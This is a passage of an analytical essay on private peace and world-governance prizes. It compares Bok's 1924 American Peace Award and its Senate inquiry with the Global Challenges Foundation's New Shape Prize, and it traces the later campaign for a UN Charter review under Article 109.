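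Bok's diagnosis was almost the same as Szombatfalvy's. He told The Michigan Daily (1924) that a survey of several hundred thousand Americans had found general agreement that war must end, but that nobody seemed to have a plan for ending it. There were already plenty of plans, though. De Benedetti's *Alternative Strategies in the American Peace Movement in the 1920s* describes groups arguing over the League, a world court, arbitration treaties, collective sanctions and a legal ban on war.

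According to TIME's *Political Notes*, published about two months before the offer was due to expire, Bok would pay 50,000 dollars when his jury chose a plan. He would pay another 50,000 only if the Senate approved the plan "in substance and intent" or the jury decided that it had enough popular support. *World Peace Plans*, a newspaper item from before the judging, puts the whole prize at 50,000 dollars, but that was only the first instalment.

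Esther Everett Lape, a writer, ran the contest from New York. By The Michigan Daily's account, her office supplied the rules to 250,000 people and received 22,165 plans. That is eight times as many entries as the New Shape Prize received. Elihu Root, a former Secretary of State, chaired a jury of seven.

In January 1924 the organisers published the winning plan without its author's name. It had two parts. The United States would join the Permanent Court of International Justice, usually called the World Court, on terms that President Harding had already proposed. It would also extend its cooperation with the League, without becoming a member, on five conditions:

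- The League would rely on moral force and public opinion instead of the military and economic force implied in its founding treaty.
- The Monroe Doctrine, by which the United States opposed European interference in the Americas, would remain in place.
- The United States would take on obligations under the Treaty of Versailles only by act of Congress.
- Membership of the League would be open to all nations.
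- The development of international law would continue.

Nearly every clause of the plan answered an objection senators had already raised against the League. Charles Levermore, who wrote it, was a retired college president and secretary of the New York Peace Society. He conceded in The Harvard Crimson's *Levermore Admits Plan Is Impracticable* that it was really a plan for cooperation and perhaps "a very short step". Jury member Ellen Fitz Pendleton agreed that the step was short but added that "it is the longest the American people are prepared to take". Unlike the New Shape jury, Bok's jury had therefore put acceptability first.

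The *Detroit Free Press*, in a comment that *The Michigan Daily* reprinted, thought even this step was too long. It called the plan impractical because the administration, the Senate and the people would refuse it. But the *New York World* wrote that the plan would pass if the president and two thirds of the senators stood up for what they privately believed.

### The public vote

Besides waiting for consent, Bok tried to measure it. Newspapers and magazines printed a ballot, and he expected millions of people to return it. The Harvard Crimson's *Says Bok Plan Will Clarify U.S* defended the vote as a chance for Americans to give an opinion on foreign relations separately from other issues. Brand Blanshard, a philosopher at the University of Michigan, similarly argued in The Michigan Daily that the 1920 defeat of the party that supported the League did not prove that voters had rejected every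 item in its programme.

TIME reported 534,177 votes for the plan and 76,381 against, or 87.5 percent in favour. The percentage means little, because people who chose to fill in a ballot were not a fair sample of the public. The turnout is more informative. The Michigan Daily had forecast about as many votes as in a presidential election, when 25 to 30 million Americans voted. The plan's supporters were about 2 percent of that number, which the jury decided was not enough.

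Public opinion may still have been friendlier than the turnout suggests. According to American Foreign Relations' *Internationalism*, voters in 1920 would almost surely have approved a scaled-down League that did not automatically guarantee its members' territory. If so, Bok mainly lacked the Senate's consent.

### The Senate's inquiry

Several senators attacked the plan as soon as it appeared. Henrik Shipstead of Minnesota called it thinly veiled propaganda for the League and was surprised that grown men would seek world peace with a money prize. George Moses of New Hampshire said it was "the same mouse we trapped in 1920". *Bok Peace Plan* reports that about a week later the Senate made Moses chairman of a five-member committee to investigate whether organised propaganda was behind the plan and whether foreigners were trying to influence American policy.

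Critics also questioned the judging. *Inquiry on Bok Award Planned* reports that a group of leading Republicans claimed the judges had never read the manuscripts. They said that Root had been too ill to work for at least three months, that another juror had been abroad, and that there was no record of the full jury meeting. They wanted the Post Office to treat the contest as a fraud. In TIME's *National Affairs*, disappointed entrants alleged that the jury was packed with friends of the League and that 22 young women had read and discarded most of the plans. According to *Peacemongers at War*, one entrant, a lawyer, sued Bok and valued the publicity Bok had gained from the award at $200,000.

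Using preliminary readers was reasonable, since one person spending ten minutes on each plan would have needed almost 3,700 hours to read them all. The New Shape Prize also used panels to reduce the field. The suspicion about the jury's opinions was better founded. Root had helped to draft the World Court's statute in 1920, and another juror, Edward House, had been President Wilson's closest adviser when Wilson was negotiating the League. They may have judged honestly, but it is not surprising that they chose a plan to join the Court and work with the League.

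Bok appeared before the committee on 21 January. He said he had paid every penny of the costs himself but would not say how much he had spent on advertising the plan. "This is my business," he told the senators, as *Examined by Senate* reports, and he still refused after half an hour of questions. Senator Caraway warned him that people would suspect something was wrong. Senator Reed called the award's literature propaganda. When Bok asked him to define the word, Reed replied, according to the Hawera & Normanby Star's *World Peace* (1924), that a man who didn't know had no business "undertaking to regulate the affairs of the world".

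The next day Bok invited the senators to choose a plan themselves from the 22,000 submitted, according to the Evening Post's *Let Committee Decide* (1924). He offered to pay its author $100,000 and finance a national vote on it. The committee evidently never chose one, and told Bok it would not recall him. *Bok Peace Prize*, a later biographical account, says the inquiry ended because Lape and her friend Eleanor Roosevelt, who also helped run the contest, testified so well. That may give them too much credit, since the same account gets the prize total wrong.

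### What became of the plan

The full Senate never seriously considered Levermore's plan, and the jury did not change its mind about the vote. In early 1925 TIME rated his chances of receiving the second 50,000 dollars as small. The offer was due to lapse on 5 March, and there is no sign that he received the money.

The Senate did later approve part of the plan, agreeing on 27 January 1926, almost eleven months after the deadline, to join the World Court. The vote was 76 to 17, according to Lien's *The Senate Reservations in Geneva*, with five reservations that all 48 other signatories had to accept. They did not accept all five as written. One would have let the United States stop the Court from giving an advisory opinion on any matter in which it claimed an interest. President Franklin Roosevelt tried again in 1935, but the vote was 52 to 36, according to The Spectator's *America and the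 Court* (1935), seven votes short of the necessary two thirds. The United States never joined the Court or the League.

Bok deserves little credit even for the vote of 1926. The U.S. State Department's *Senate Resolution No. 5* (1926) traces the proposal to a message that Harding sent in February 1923, more than four months before Bok announced his prize. But Bok's organisation did move from collecting designs to seeking consent. By 1925 its New York staff were spending most of their time trying to get the Court resolution to the Senate floor, and this campaign may have done more for the plan than the contest had.

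Both Bok and Levermore said that the discussion mattered more than the plan. According to The Harvard Crimson's *A Million Plans for Peace*, Bok reported success before the jury had chosen a winner, because newspapers had written about the award and librarians had noticed a rush for books on foreign relations. By that standard the contest could hardly have failed. The interest did not last. Edward Filene, a Boston merchant, offered 50,000 dollars for peace plans in Europe, and another American prize drew more than 5,000 entries, according to TIME's *International*. When that prize went to David Starr Jordan of Stanford for an educational plan to be carried out largely by committees, The Harvard Crimson's *Peace Through Committees* (1924) remarked that peace prizes drew less notice as they multiplied.

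### Bok's condition applied to the New Shape Prize

| | American Peace Award | New Shape Prize |
|---|---|---|
| Entries | 22,165 | 2,702 |
| Money offered | 100,000 dollars (about 1.5 million in 2018 prices) | 5 million dollars |
| Paid at the award | 50,000 dollars to one winner (about 730,000 in 2018 prices) | 600,000 dollars to each of three winners |
| Payable only on acceptance | 50,000 dollars | Nothing |
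| Public vote on the winning plan | 610,558 votes | None |

Under Bok's terms, each New Shape winner would have received 300,000 dollars in May 2018 and another 300,000 if the plan won acceptance. The foundation would first have had to specify whose acceptance counted. Samarasinghe's plan might have needed a vote by the governing body of one UN agency, and Zanganehpour's might have needed a city to decide to use the platform. The plan by Lopez-Claros, Dahl and Groff would have needed a new UN Charter.

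The length of the offer would have mattered almost as much. Levermore had 13 months, which is too short even for an uncontroversial change to the Charter. The enlargement of the Security Council, which all five permanent members ratified, took 20 months from the Assembly's vote in 1963 to its entry into force. A popular vote would have been no easier to win. Bok's jury thought the support of about 2 percent of voters was too small, and the same share of the world's adults would be roughly 100 million people.

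Such a condition might have changed what entrants proposed more than whether governments adopted it. If half the reward had depended on governments, teams would have had a reason to find out what governments wanted, and probably to propose less ambitious reforms. After the award, the incentive to seek adoption would have been weak. If Lopez-Claros and his colleagues had put the chance of a new Charter at one in a hundred, the promise of 300,000 dollars would have been worth 3,000 dollars to them. They could have done little to improve that chance, just as Levermore had no means of persuading the Senate.

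Bok's method does have a practical advantage for the sponsor, because anyone who read the terms knew why he might keep half the money. If the Global Challenges Foundation had reserved its unpaid 3.2 million dollars for plans that some public body adopted, and said so at the start, it would have had a good reason to withhold the money and could have offered it later to whoever secured an agreement.

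### Agreement as a problem of design

The terms of a design affect who will agree to it, so design and consent are not as separate as the first objection implies. The 1987 treaty to protect the ozone layer restricted trade in the harmful chemicals with countries that stayed outside. Three years later its members set up a fund to help poorer countries pay for substitutes, and China and India, which had held back, joined within two years. The remedy was cheap for both countries partly because the negotiators had arranged for others to share the expense.

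A contest could ask for terms of this sort, such as an offer that would persuade a particular group of states to accept inspections. It would have to reward acceptability explicitly, which the published New Shape criteria did not. Entrants would also need to know what governments say in private, which diplomats know but outsiders generally don't. An open call is therefore less obviously suited to finding these terms than to finding a new kind of assembly.

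Franklin Roosevelt, then out of office, drafted an entry for Bok's contest that proposed a new organisation to replace the League, but he did not submit it because his wife was helping to run the contest. Some historians believe that he drew on the draft twenty years later as president, when the United States was planning the UN. The link is uncertain, and Roosevelt had many other sources by then. But it fits the argument that a rejected blueprint may become useful in a crisis, and suggests that an author's later position can matter more than the jury's verdict.

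These replies answer only part of the objection. The Commission and Levermore both limited their proposals to what they thought governments would accept, and governments still refused most of them. An entrant who wants states to submit to binding decisions is asking for far more, and better drafting alone is unlikely to persuade them.

### The right to commission a design

The second objection, raised in Senator Reed's remark to Bok, is that donors have no mandate. Nobody had elected Bok, and he would not tell an elected committee what he was spending to influence American foreign policy. Szombatfalvy had no mandate either when he chose which risks his competition would cover and declared states "far too sovereign".

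Evanoff presses this point in the same article that questions how essay contests are judged. He argues that a prize can be political even if its criteria are objective, and cites the prizes for plans to leave the euro and the European Union as contests that could serve narrow interests. A contest also continues to produce winners and losers for years after the award, and he writes that sponsors "cannot claim credit for benefits while disavowing harms". If the New Shape Prize had led to a new international order, some states would have lost power and others might have fought the change, so the foundation had a duty to consider the consequences beforehand.

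He proposes that national governments set guidelines for prizes and intervene against abuses. He wants sponsors to consult experts and the public before, during and after a contest, put reasonable safeguards in place, and redress justified grievances. Committees with members from different parts of society would help to set the agenda and oversee the work.

The foundation met some of these demands. It let anyone enter, published its shortlist and asked participants at the Forum for their views in an online questionnaire. But it did all this after it had chosen the question. The public could suggest how to make binding global decisions but had no comparable opportunity to say whether it wanted them. Bok had to appear before five senators, but entrants who felt misled about the 5 million dollars had no independent body to turn to.

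Rob Reich, a political philosopher at Stanford University, argues in *Just Giving* (2018) that a large gift is an exercise of power, and that citizens should examine it instead of simply being grateful. A company that displeases its customers loses money and a politician who displeases voters loses office, but a foundation can carry on regardless. His main American example is the Rockefeller Foundation. When John D. Rockefeller asked Congress to charter it, his advisers offered to let a group of public officials and university presidents reject its trustees. The Senate still did not pass the bill, and New York State chartered the foundation in 1913.

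Reich still sees a role for foundations. Because they answer to neither voters nor customers, they can take long-term risks and try ideas that a government facing an election would avoid. He thinks this freedom is compatible with democracy if the public can then judge the results and decide whether to adopt them. The New Shape Prize only partly fits this defence. Few governments would pay for plans to reduce their own sovereignty, but the foundation did not publish the reasons for the panels' choices, and the public could not compare the selected ideas with the 98 percent the panels rejected.

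Participants at the Forum discussed the influence of money on politics but did not extend the discussion to the host's money. Dahl reports that panel speakers said some companies were now larger than most states, that business ran the world through lobbying, and that corporate money should be kept out of politics. A fortune made on the stock market had paid for the event. The foundation's money gave one man's view of world politics an audience that other people's views did not have, although the foundation wasn't lobbying for a company's profits.

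### The sovereignty objection

In *Should We Take Global Governance Seriously?*, John Bolton (2000), then at the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, objects to global governance itself, whoever funds it. He divided American opinion into "Globalists" and "Americanists". In his view, the Globalists were few, highly educated and tireless, and had advanced treaty by treaty, on subjects from labour to the environment, while their opponents paid no attention. He thought this weakened popular sovereignty, constitutional government and the country's freedom to choose its own domestic and foreign policies.

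The strongest part of this objection is that voters could not dismiss most of the people who made their laws. American voters can remove a Congress that passes a bad law and elect another to repeal it. They could not remove a majority in a world assembly, because most of its members would answer to other countries' voters or to none. In the assembly that Lopez-Claros, Dahl and Groff proposed, the United States would have 5.3 percent of the seats and no veto. Szombatfalvy did not want to require member states to be democracies, so delegates whom nobody had freely elected could have helped make laws for Americans.

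In a later book, Bolton warned against plans to "cede some of our sovereignty to institutions that other nations will also influence". The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, called this a consensus view on the American right but answered that the United States regularly departs from the seventeenth-century idea that states should be free of outside interference. That is true, and every treaty limits what a government may do. But Bolton's argument is much stronger against joining a legislature than against signing a treaty, because a state can read a treaty's obligations before it signs, while joining a legislature means agreeing to obey laws that others have not yet written.

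The argument from popular sovereignty is weaker on problems that cross borders. Americans cannot vote out a foreign government whose emissions warm their climate, so their control over their own future is already incomplete. Deciding jointly with other countries might give them more control in practice, even though they would sometimes be outvoted. The argument also gives no support to rulers who hold power without free elections, such as those of China and Russia, who defend their sovereignty as firmly as the United States does.

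Anne-Marie Slaughter, an American scholar of international law who favours stronger global institutions, accepted part of the concern in *Building Global Democracy* (Slaughter, 2000), published in the same issue of the journal. She pointed out that non-governmental organisations do not necessarily represent the world's peoples. She wrote that governments do, and elected members of national parliaments especially, but that the designers of global institutions often leave them out. She suggested that the UN host networks of national legislators. Her point counts against Samarasinghe's plan to seat businesses and NGOs on UN governing boards. It applies less to the plan by Lopez-Claros and his colleagues, in which national parliaments would choose the first representatives.

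Bolton's view also mattered to the competition in practice, because he became President Trump's national security adviser in April 2018, seven weeks before the foundation announced the winners. Anyone who wanted American consent to a binding world authority would have had to overcome his opposition, and he had argued against the idea for nearly twenty years.

### What a donor can decide

A prize has no legal force, which is the best answer to the charge of illegitimacy. The foundation could choose a question, judges and winners, but only states could turn an entry into law. Bok's prize drew more entries, held a national vote and got coverage in newspapers across the country, but he still could not make the Senate debate his plan. The two objections therefore weaken each other. If powerful states refuse consent, the donor has imposed nothing, and if they consent through their own constitutional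 procedures, the new institution has a mandate that doesn't depend on him.

This answer applies least well to Zanganehpour's plan, because he hoped eventually to build institutions that would challenge the authority of states. Citizens would join his platform voluntarily, but joining does not give them the right to make rules for neighbours who don't join.

Donors can also gain influence without any formal decision. They help choose which problems people discuss and which experts are heard. They can pay for a permanent staff to promote the winning idea, as Bok did for the World Court, and finance the institutions directly. The Gates Foundation is among the largest contributors to the World Health Organization and earmarks much of its money for particular programmes. This gives it continuing influence over the organisation's work, which a single payment to three authors does not provide.

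A sponsor who wants a better mandate could give elected politicians part of the choice, as Bok offered the Senate committee. The Global Challenges Foundation might have asked legislators from several countries, including some permanent members of the Security Council, to pick one of its winners from the shortlist. They would probably have chosen a cautious plan, but they would have had some reason to defend it at home. The foundation would also have learned from their objections to the other plans where consent was missing.

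## What became of the winners, the working groups and the ideas

Bok's organisation ended up campaigning for consent, and the Global Challenges Foundation has moved more slowly in the same direction. In June 2018, within weeks of the awards, the foundation began the New Shape Process, which set up working groups to develop ideas from the competition. Eight years later, it is one of several donors to a campaign for the UN Charter review conference that member states put off in 1955.

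### The working groups of 2018 and 2019

The foundation created five international groups and gave them four months. According to the Paris Peace Forum's *The New Shape Process (NSP)* (2018), they were to refine, enhance or supplement the "building blocks" that had emerged from the competition. They would present their models in November at the Forum, a new annual meeting of governments and civil society.

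Those terms let the groups use only the useful parts of a design. They also let the foundation support proposals the jury had not chosen. Common Home of Humanity, one of the five groups, developed the condominium proposal of Paulo Magalhães, a finalist who had not won. Together First formed around Samarasinghe's United Nations Association in Britain, and Lopez-Claros, Dahl and Groff led another group. There is little public record of the other two.

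The fullest record comes from Dahl and colleagues. They recruited three more members, including Sylvia Karlsson-Vinkhuyzen of Wageningen University in the Netherlands, and issued a summary of their proposal in November 2018. They presented it to several audiences, none of which had the power to adopt it. They spoke in Paris that month, and also at a meeting of chief justices in New Delhi and at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank in Washington. The Baha'i International Community hosted a presentation in New York, and a parliamentary group on the Baha'is heard the plan at Westminster.

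In February 2019 the group spent three days in Porto with Common Home of Humanity and a representative of Together First. Two weeks later, in Stockholm, it defended selected parts of its plan before outside experts the foundation had invited. This was a more serious test than the half hour in front of the jury, because the experts could concentrate on a few components. Dahl and colleagues do not report what the experts concluded, but the foundation was still discussing further work with them in October 2019.

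### A book, an organisation and a second Charter

Cambridge University Press published the group's expanded plan in January 2020, under the same title as the prize entry, and made it free to read online. By then the authors were turning the working group into a permanent organisation, the Global Governance Forum. Lopez-Claros was still its executive director and chair in October 2025.

The Forum's main product is *A Second United Nations Charter* (2024), a complete redraft of the UN Charter. The Forum published it in time for the Summit of the Future, a UN meeting of heads of state and government in New York that September. A team of academics, practitioners and other experts had worked on the draft for more than a year and a half, meeting four times in Europe for several days each time.

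Lopez-Claros explained the draft at a symposium in October 2025. According to the Fiker Institute's *Reforming the UN Charter*, he sorted its proposals into three kinds:

- removing dead text, such as the clauses on "enemy states" of the Second World War and on trusteeship, the system by which the UN supervised certain colonies
- adding subjects that were missing in 1945, above all climate change, with an Earth System Council to coordinate environmental policy and oversee the treaties
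- redistributing power, through a reformed Security Council and eventually a parliamentary assembly

The new draft would require smaller concessions from the permanent members than the 2018 entry, which would have abolished the veto and given a weighted General Assembly the power to pass binding laws. Andrew Strauss, an American law professor, told the symposium that under the Second Charter a parliamentary assembly, elected by voters or national parliaments, would sit beside a reformed General Assembly. Together the two bodies could override a veto in specific cases. In extreme crises that threatened human existence, they could also adopt binding measures, which the International Court of Justice would review. Otherwise, Strauss expected the parliamentary assembly to influence governments mainly through publicity and moral authority.

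The redraft therefore comes closer to the competition's condition of acceptability but is still far from meeting it. The United States, China and Russia would each have to ratify a text that lets other countries overrule their vetoes.

Tenia Kyriazi, a lawyer at Middlesex University Dubai, saw more promise in reinterpreting the existing Charter. One of her examples was that states came to accept Security Council resolutions as valid even when a permanent member abstained, without amending the text. The fallback in the 2018 entry is similar, since a large majority would change the amendment rule by acting as if it no longer applied. But the permanent members accepted the practice on abstentions because it suited them, and they would have good reason to resist a change to the amendment rule.

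Vernon Pedersen, a historian at the American University of Sharjah, made the more basic criticism that the UN's successes, such as its support for decolonisation, came from shifts in power rather than the design of its institutions. If so, a better charter would help only after the balance of power had changed. Pedersen still wanted to replace the veto with weighted voting, so he evidently thought design mattered somewhat.

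### A campaign for a conference

The campaign for a review conference began elsewhere, at a UN civil society conference in Nairobi in May 2024, as one of 20 coalitions that formed before the Summit of the Future. The Global Governance Forum's *Article 109, for a renewed UN Charter* explains that volunteers ran the campaign under the name UN Charter Reform Coalition and that the Forum hosted it on its website.

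By the end of that year the volunteers had found that they could not do enough alongside their other jobs. Sofía García, now the campaign's director of advocacy, says in the Portuguese newspaper Diário de Notícias (*Sofía García*) that Heba Aly then took charge and found donors, and that the organisation was formally established in May 2025. Aly had previously run The New Humanitarian, a news organisation (Cserep 2026, *Heba Aly on the fight to give two-thirds of the world*). The coalition relaunched in New York on 22 September 2025 under a new name, Article 109, with former leaders as speakers. Democracy Without Borders reported that two of them, Mary Robinson of Ireland and Alexander De Croo of Belgium, had once been wary of reviewing the Charter.

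The Global Challenges Foundation's *Article 109 Coalition launches at UNGA* (2025) confirms that the foundation supports the coalition but gives no sum. The Minderoo Foundation, founded by the Australian mining magnate Andrew Forrest, pledged 1.7 million Australian dollars (about 1.1 million US dollars) for a permanent staff, work with governments and efforts to build wider public support. The part of the prize fund that the Global Challenges Foundation did not pay out in 2018 was almost three times as large as that pledge.

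Private donors are again funding an attempt to change world politics, but the complaint about mandates applies less to this campaign than it did to the prize. The donors are asking states whether they want to review the Charter, and each state would have one vote at the conference. The coalition also avoids recommending a particular design. PeaceNexus' *Article 109*, which describes the foundation's help with the coalition's organisation, says the aim is to make Charter renewal a normal idea "without prescribing specific institutional outcomes". Although the winners' organisation supplied a complete draft, the campaign is not asking governments to adopt it. Szombatfalvy had wanted a detailed proposal first, whereas the coalition wants to secure a forum for negotiation before it argues about the result.

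The coalition published this timetable:

| Date | Planned step |
|---|---|
| End of 2025 | At least 100 civil society organisations and six governments as champions |
| 2026 | A group of friendly governments attracts more members |
| 2027 | The General Assembly votes to call a review conference |
| 2028–2030 | Preparation and worldwide consultation |
| 2030 | The conference begins |

García was more cautious in July 2026. She said that tension between states was at its peak and that the coalition did not want to open the Charter yet. "We are dreamers, but we are not crazy," she said. The coalition planned to spend 2026 and 2027 preparing for a better moment. Under that plan, a conference could still begin in 2030, but an Assembly vote in 2027 now looks optimistic.

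García said that almost every diplomat she meets worries that hostile governments would use a review to weaken the existing Charter. The coalition replies that the present text stands until states ratify another under the Charter's strict rules. That reply is sound for formal amendments, but Ryan (2026), in *Reviewing the UN Charter*, points out that the conference could also issue declarations that need no ratification. Governments that wanted to dilute commitments on human rights or women's equality might try to do so in those declarations. Ryan suggests that the resolution calling the conference should limit its scope, and that delegates should begin by reaffirming the Charter's purposes and principles.

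The permanent members' power to refuse ratification is the harder problem, but supporters of a review have an encouraging precedent. When the Assembly voted to enlarge the Security Council in 1963, France and the Soviet Union voted against and the United Kingdom and the United States abstained, yet all four ratified the change within two years. The coalition cites a doctoral thesis by Mahmoud Sharei, who found the same pattern when members enlarged the Economic and Social Council in 1963 and 1971. He thought parliaments and citizens had in effect overruled the diplomats in New York.

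These cases show that a vote against an amendment need not be final, but they are weak evidence about the veto because each enlargement left the permanent members' privileges intact. Ryan concedes this and bases his argument on what a conference could achieve even if the five rejected every amendment. Governments could agree, for example, to apply the existing rule that a party to a dispute must abstain when the Council votes on its peaceful settlement. Parties rarely do so now. Governments could also build on the Assembly's 2022 decision to hold a debate within ten working days of any veto. The Assembly could take some of these steps without a review conference, as it did in 2022.

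### Where governments stood in November 2026

No state or group of states had brought about a conference by November 2026, though several states had spoken in favour of one. Ryan was still urging governments that month to start the diplomatic groundwork. The table combines Ryan's examples with those in *Momentum, Finally, To Change the UN Charter*, a Truthdig article by the advocate Justin Haner.

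| Government | When | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil, India and South Africa | November 2024 | Called jointly for a review conference under Article 109 |
| Kazakhstan and The Gambia | September 2025 | Endorsed Article 109 |
| Romania | Mid-2026 | Called in the General Assembly for states to invoke it |
| Germany | Mid-2026 | Found the initiative "interesting" and worth thinking about |
| Japan | September 2026 | Said that the Charter should be reviewed |

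Only the first six governments in the table clearly support using Article 109. That matches the coalition's target of six champions, if a government that endorses the idea counts as a champion, but it is less than 5 percent of the 129 votes needed in the Assembly. Haner also notes that 148 countries called for UN reform in September 2025, but most could want a larger Security Council or a cheaper secretariat without wanting to reopen the whole Charter.

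Support could come from many countries at once. Africa has 54 UN members, so if their governments decided together to seek a conference, the campaign would have more than a third of the votes it needs. They would probably want a promise of permanent seats in return. The coalition briefed diplomats in Addis Ababa during the African Union's summit in February 2025.

Kyrgyzstan's actions have so far fallen short of expectations. Haner wrote in July that its president, Sadyr Japarov, had told his diplomats to consider Charter amendments and had promised to put them forward in September. Japarov did address the General Assembly on reform that September. Anews' *Kyrgyz president calls for UN decisions to be treated as binding* (2026) reports that he proposed a public register of whether states carry out UN resolutions, with escalating measures against those that persistently fail to, and asked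 the permanent members to refrain voluntarily from using the veto in such cases. Interfax's *Президент Киргизии предложил реформировать ООН* reports that he also wanted two permanent Council seats for Africa and one for Latin America, and that he said Kyrgyzstan would submit its proposals formally once it joined the Council in January 2027. New permanent seats would require a Charter amendment, but neither report mentions a review conference.

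The campaign has more support among former leaders than among serving ones. In June 2026 the Club de Madrid, a forum of more than 100 former heads of state and government, recommended an Article 109 conference to shift power towards poorer countries and give international institutions more authority and money. The coalition says its staff presented the idea at the meeting that produced the recommendation (Article 109, 2026). This was not an independent endorsement, because the Club had already joined the coalition, as it announced in *80 years of an unfulfilled promise*. The Club was also less definite in its policy brief than in the headline recommendation. In the brief, it said that states could create a founding moment like that of 1945 through Article 109 "or otherwise".

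None of the permanent members is on the list of supporters. The Stimson Center's brief on Article 109 treats China's recent diplomacy as an encouraging sign, because China used its presidency of the Security Council in May 2026 to hold a debate on upholding the Charter. But China also spoke there of safeguarding the outcome of the Second World War, which gave it its permanent seat, so it may be defending the Charter because it wants to keep it as it is.

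### Groff's commission and the Pact for the Future

Maja Groff also became convenor of the Climate Governance Commission, an international group that the foundation supported. Its co-chairs were Mary Robinson, the former Ecuadorian foreign minister María Fernanda Espinosa, and Johan Rockström, who had spoken at the New Shape Forum as a member of the foundation's board. The commission published its main report in November 2023, shortly before governments began negotiating the Pact for the Future, which they adopted at the Summit of the Future in September 2024.

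The commission's timing was good. It wanted the UN to declare a planetary emergency and convene an emergency platform, which would quickly bring together governments, international agencies and others to coordinate their response. For the longer term, it proposed a stronger global environment agency and an international court for the environment. Except for the court, these measures would take far less power from states than the plan Groff had helped write for the competition.

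| Proposal | Treatment in the Pact of September 2024 |
|---|---|
| Declaration of a planetary emergency | Left out |
| Emergency platform | A request that the Secretary-General consider better responses to "complex global shocks", within existing powers |
| International court for the environment | Left out |
| Global environment agency | Left out |
| Charter review conference | Left out |
| Limits on the veto | A promise to intensify efforts to agree on its future, including possible limits |

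The prize contributed little to the partial success in the second row. Secretary-General António Guterres had proposed an emergency platform in 2021, two years before the commission's report. Governments accepted only a weak version of it because they were wary of giving him standing powers to act in a crisis.

A high-level board appointed by Guterres and led by former Liberian president Ellen Johnson Sirleaf and former Swedish prime minister Stefan Löfven also recommended that the Summit announce a Charter review conference, on Security Council reform. Governments did not take up the recommendation, although it came from the UN's own advisers and concerned only one UN organ.

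Russia objected even to the weaker text. At the opening of the Summit, it proposed an amendment and complained that delegations had never negotiated the draft together, paragraph by paragraph. African states moved that the Assembly take no action on the amendment, and a majority agreed. According to the Stimson Center's brief, Russia then dissociated itself from the Pact, which made it harder for diplomats to refer to the Pact in later negotiations. If one permanent member could cause this much difficulty over a non-binding document, its power to refuse to ratify a new Charter is a serious obstacle.

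### A campaign, a company and a law

Samarasinghe had argued that the UN lacked political will rather than ideas, and her next project, Together First, followed from that view. It campaigned for better ways of handling global catastrophic risks and tried to build public and diplomatic support for reforms that others had already proposed. It later joined with another campaign, UN2020, in the Coalition for the UN We Need, which is now a member of the Article 109 coalition. Samarasinghe went on to work on the UN's consultation for its 75th anniversary and then directed advocacy at the Open Society Foundations. Her move to campaigning took her away from the winning plan, and no UN agency has given businesses and NGOs half the seats on its governing board.

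The UN is nevertheless shrinking. In March 2025 Guterres began UN80, a review of the organisation's costs, tasks and structure, because unpaid contributions had left it short of money. Some agencies may hand over work as a result. But Samarasinghe wanted a planned transfer, with the UN first making sure that a local organisation could provide the service. An agency that closes an office because it can't pay the staff has no such plan. Nothing connects the cuts with her entry.

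Less is recorded about Zanganehpour's company than about the work of the other two winners. The company offered its software to cities and other organisations, but it is unclear whether it still operates in late 2026, and there is no sign that a national government or UN body has used the software to make decisions. The global institutions proposed in his entry, such as the parliament for citizens and its ministry of ideas, do not exist.

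Other people have taken the technical part of Zanganehpour's idea much further. In October 2024 researchers at Google DeepMind described in *Science* a system that reads the opinions of people who disagree and writes a statement that they might all accept. British participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators more often than not. Its task is close to the third step in Zanganehpour's route, and large language models can now do the drafting he had in mind for the second, but neither can oblige a mayor to act on the result.

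A finalist's idea has come closest to official adoption of any from the competition. Magalhães and Common Home of Humanity campaigned for states to recognise a stable climate as the common heritage of humankind, a legal status that already covers the deep seabed. In 2021, Portugal's parliament passed a framework climate law that commits the country to seek this recognition internationally. The law binds only Portugal and creates no charges for damaging the atmosphere, so the condominium still has no rules or fees.

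### The foundation after the prize

The Global Challenges Foundation has become a more conventional grant-maker. In *Anja Olin Pape appointed new Executive Director of GCF* (2026), the foundation describes its current methods as working with and supporting other organisations and stimulating research and debate, and does not mention prizes. The Global Commons Alliance, a network of environmental organisations, lists the foundation among its funders.

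Olin Pape took over on 1 July 2026 after six years on the staff, most recently as head of programmes, where she led the work on strengthening the UN. Her background and her stated wish to carry on in the spirit of Szombatfalvy both suggest continuity.

The list of risks has changed more than the mission. The announcement names climate change, biodiversity collapse, nuclear weapons and AI. Unlike the competition's list, its examples include AI but not extreme poverty or population growth.

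Grants suit the foundation's present aim better than another prize would. A campaign has to pay salaries for years before it knows whether it will succeed, and its staff must be able to change tactics when a government changes its mind. But the switch to grants has made the foundation's spending less transparent. Its promise for the New Shape Prize was public, so anyone could see that it paid out only 36 percent. It has not published the size of its contribution to Article 109, so outsiders cannot judge what that money is buying.

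### The difference the prize made

The prize's effect is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. Nobody can observe what would have happened, but three facts about each line of work help to estimate it: whether the author or idea was active before the competition opened, whether the foundation paid for the next step, and whether any government or UN body has acted.

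| Line of work | Active before November 2016? | Foundation support for the next step? | Official action by November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charter plan by Lopez-Claros, Dahl and Groff | The authors were, and the plan builds on one from the 1950s | Yes, through the working group | No government has adopted it |
| Campaign for a review conference | The idea dates from 1945, the coalition from 2024 | Yes, with other donors | Six governments in favour, no vote |
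| Climate Governance Commission | No | Yes, with others | The Pact left out most of its proposals |
| Samarasinghe's plan for the UN | She was, as head of a campaigning organisation | Yes, for Together First | None |
| Zanganehpour's platform | Unclear | The prize itself | None known |
| Magalhães's condominium | Yes, in a book of 2007 | Yes, through the working group | A Portuguese law of 2021 |

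The evidence that the competition made a difference is strongest for the Global Governance Forum. Lopez-Claros, Dahl and Groff wrote their plan for the competition, and the foundation then supported the working group that became the Forum, which organised the drafting of the Second Charter. All three had established careers and might have written a book anyway. It is much less likely that they would have formed a lasting organisation without a reason to write the entry together and money to continue. There is no public information on whether they spent their 600,000-dollar award on the Forum, so the later support may have mattered more.

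The prize deserves less credit for the Article 109 campaign. The winners' organisation gave the coalition a web presence, a list of eminent supporters and a worked example of a new Charter, which helped a group of volunteers. But the coalition started at a UN conference that would have taken place anyway, and its director came from journalism. Guterres's advisory board had recommended a review conference before the coalition existed. When the Brazilian president called for a comprehensive review in September 2024, the wars in Ukraine and Gaza had already made the Security Council's paralysis plain. A similar campaign would probably have existed without the prize, but with fewer drafts to refer to.

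The foundation has had a larger effect than its prize. Without a competition, it would still have had Szombatfalvy's money and his interest in a stronger UN. It could have found Groff or Samarasinghe by asking around, since both were already well known in the field, and given them grants directly. The prize gave such people an introduction, a deadline and some prestige. An open call was more plausibly necessary to find Zanganehpour, whose line of work has produced the least.

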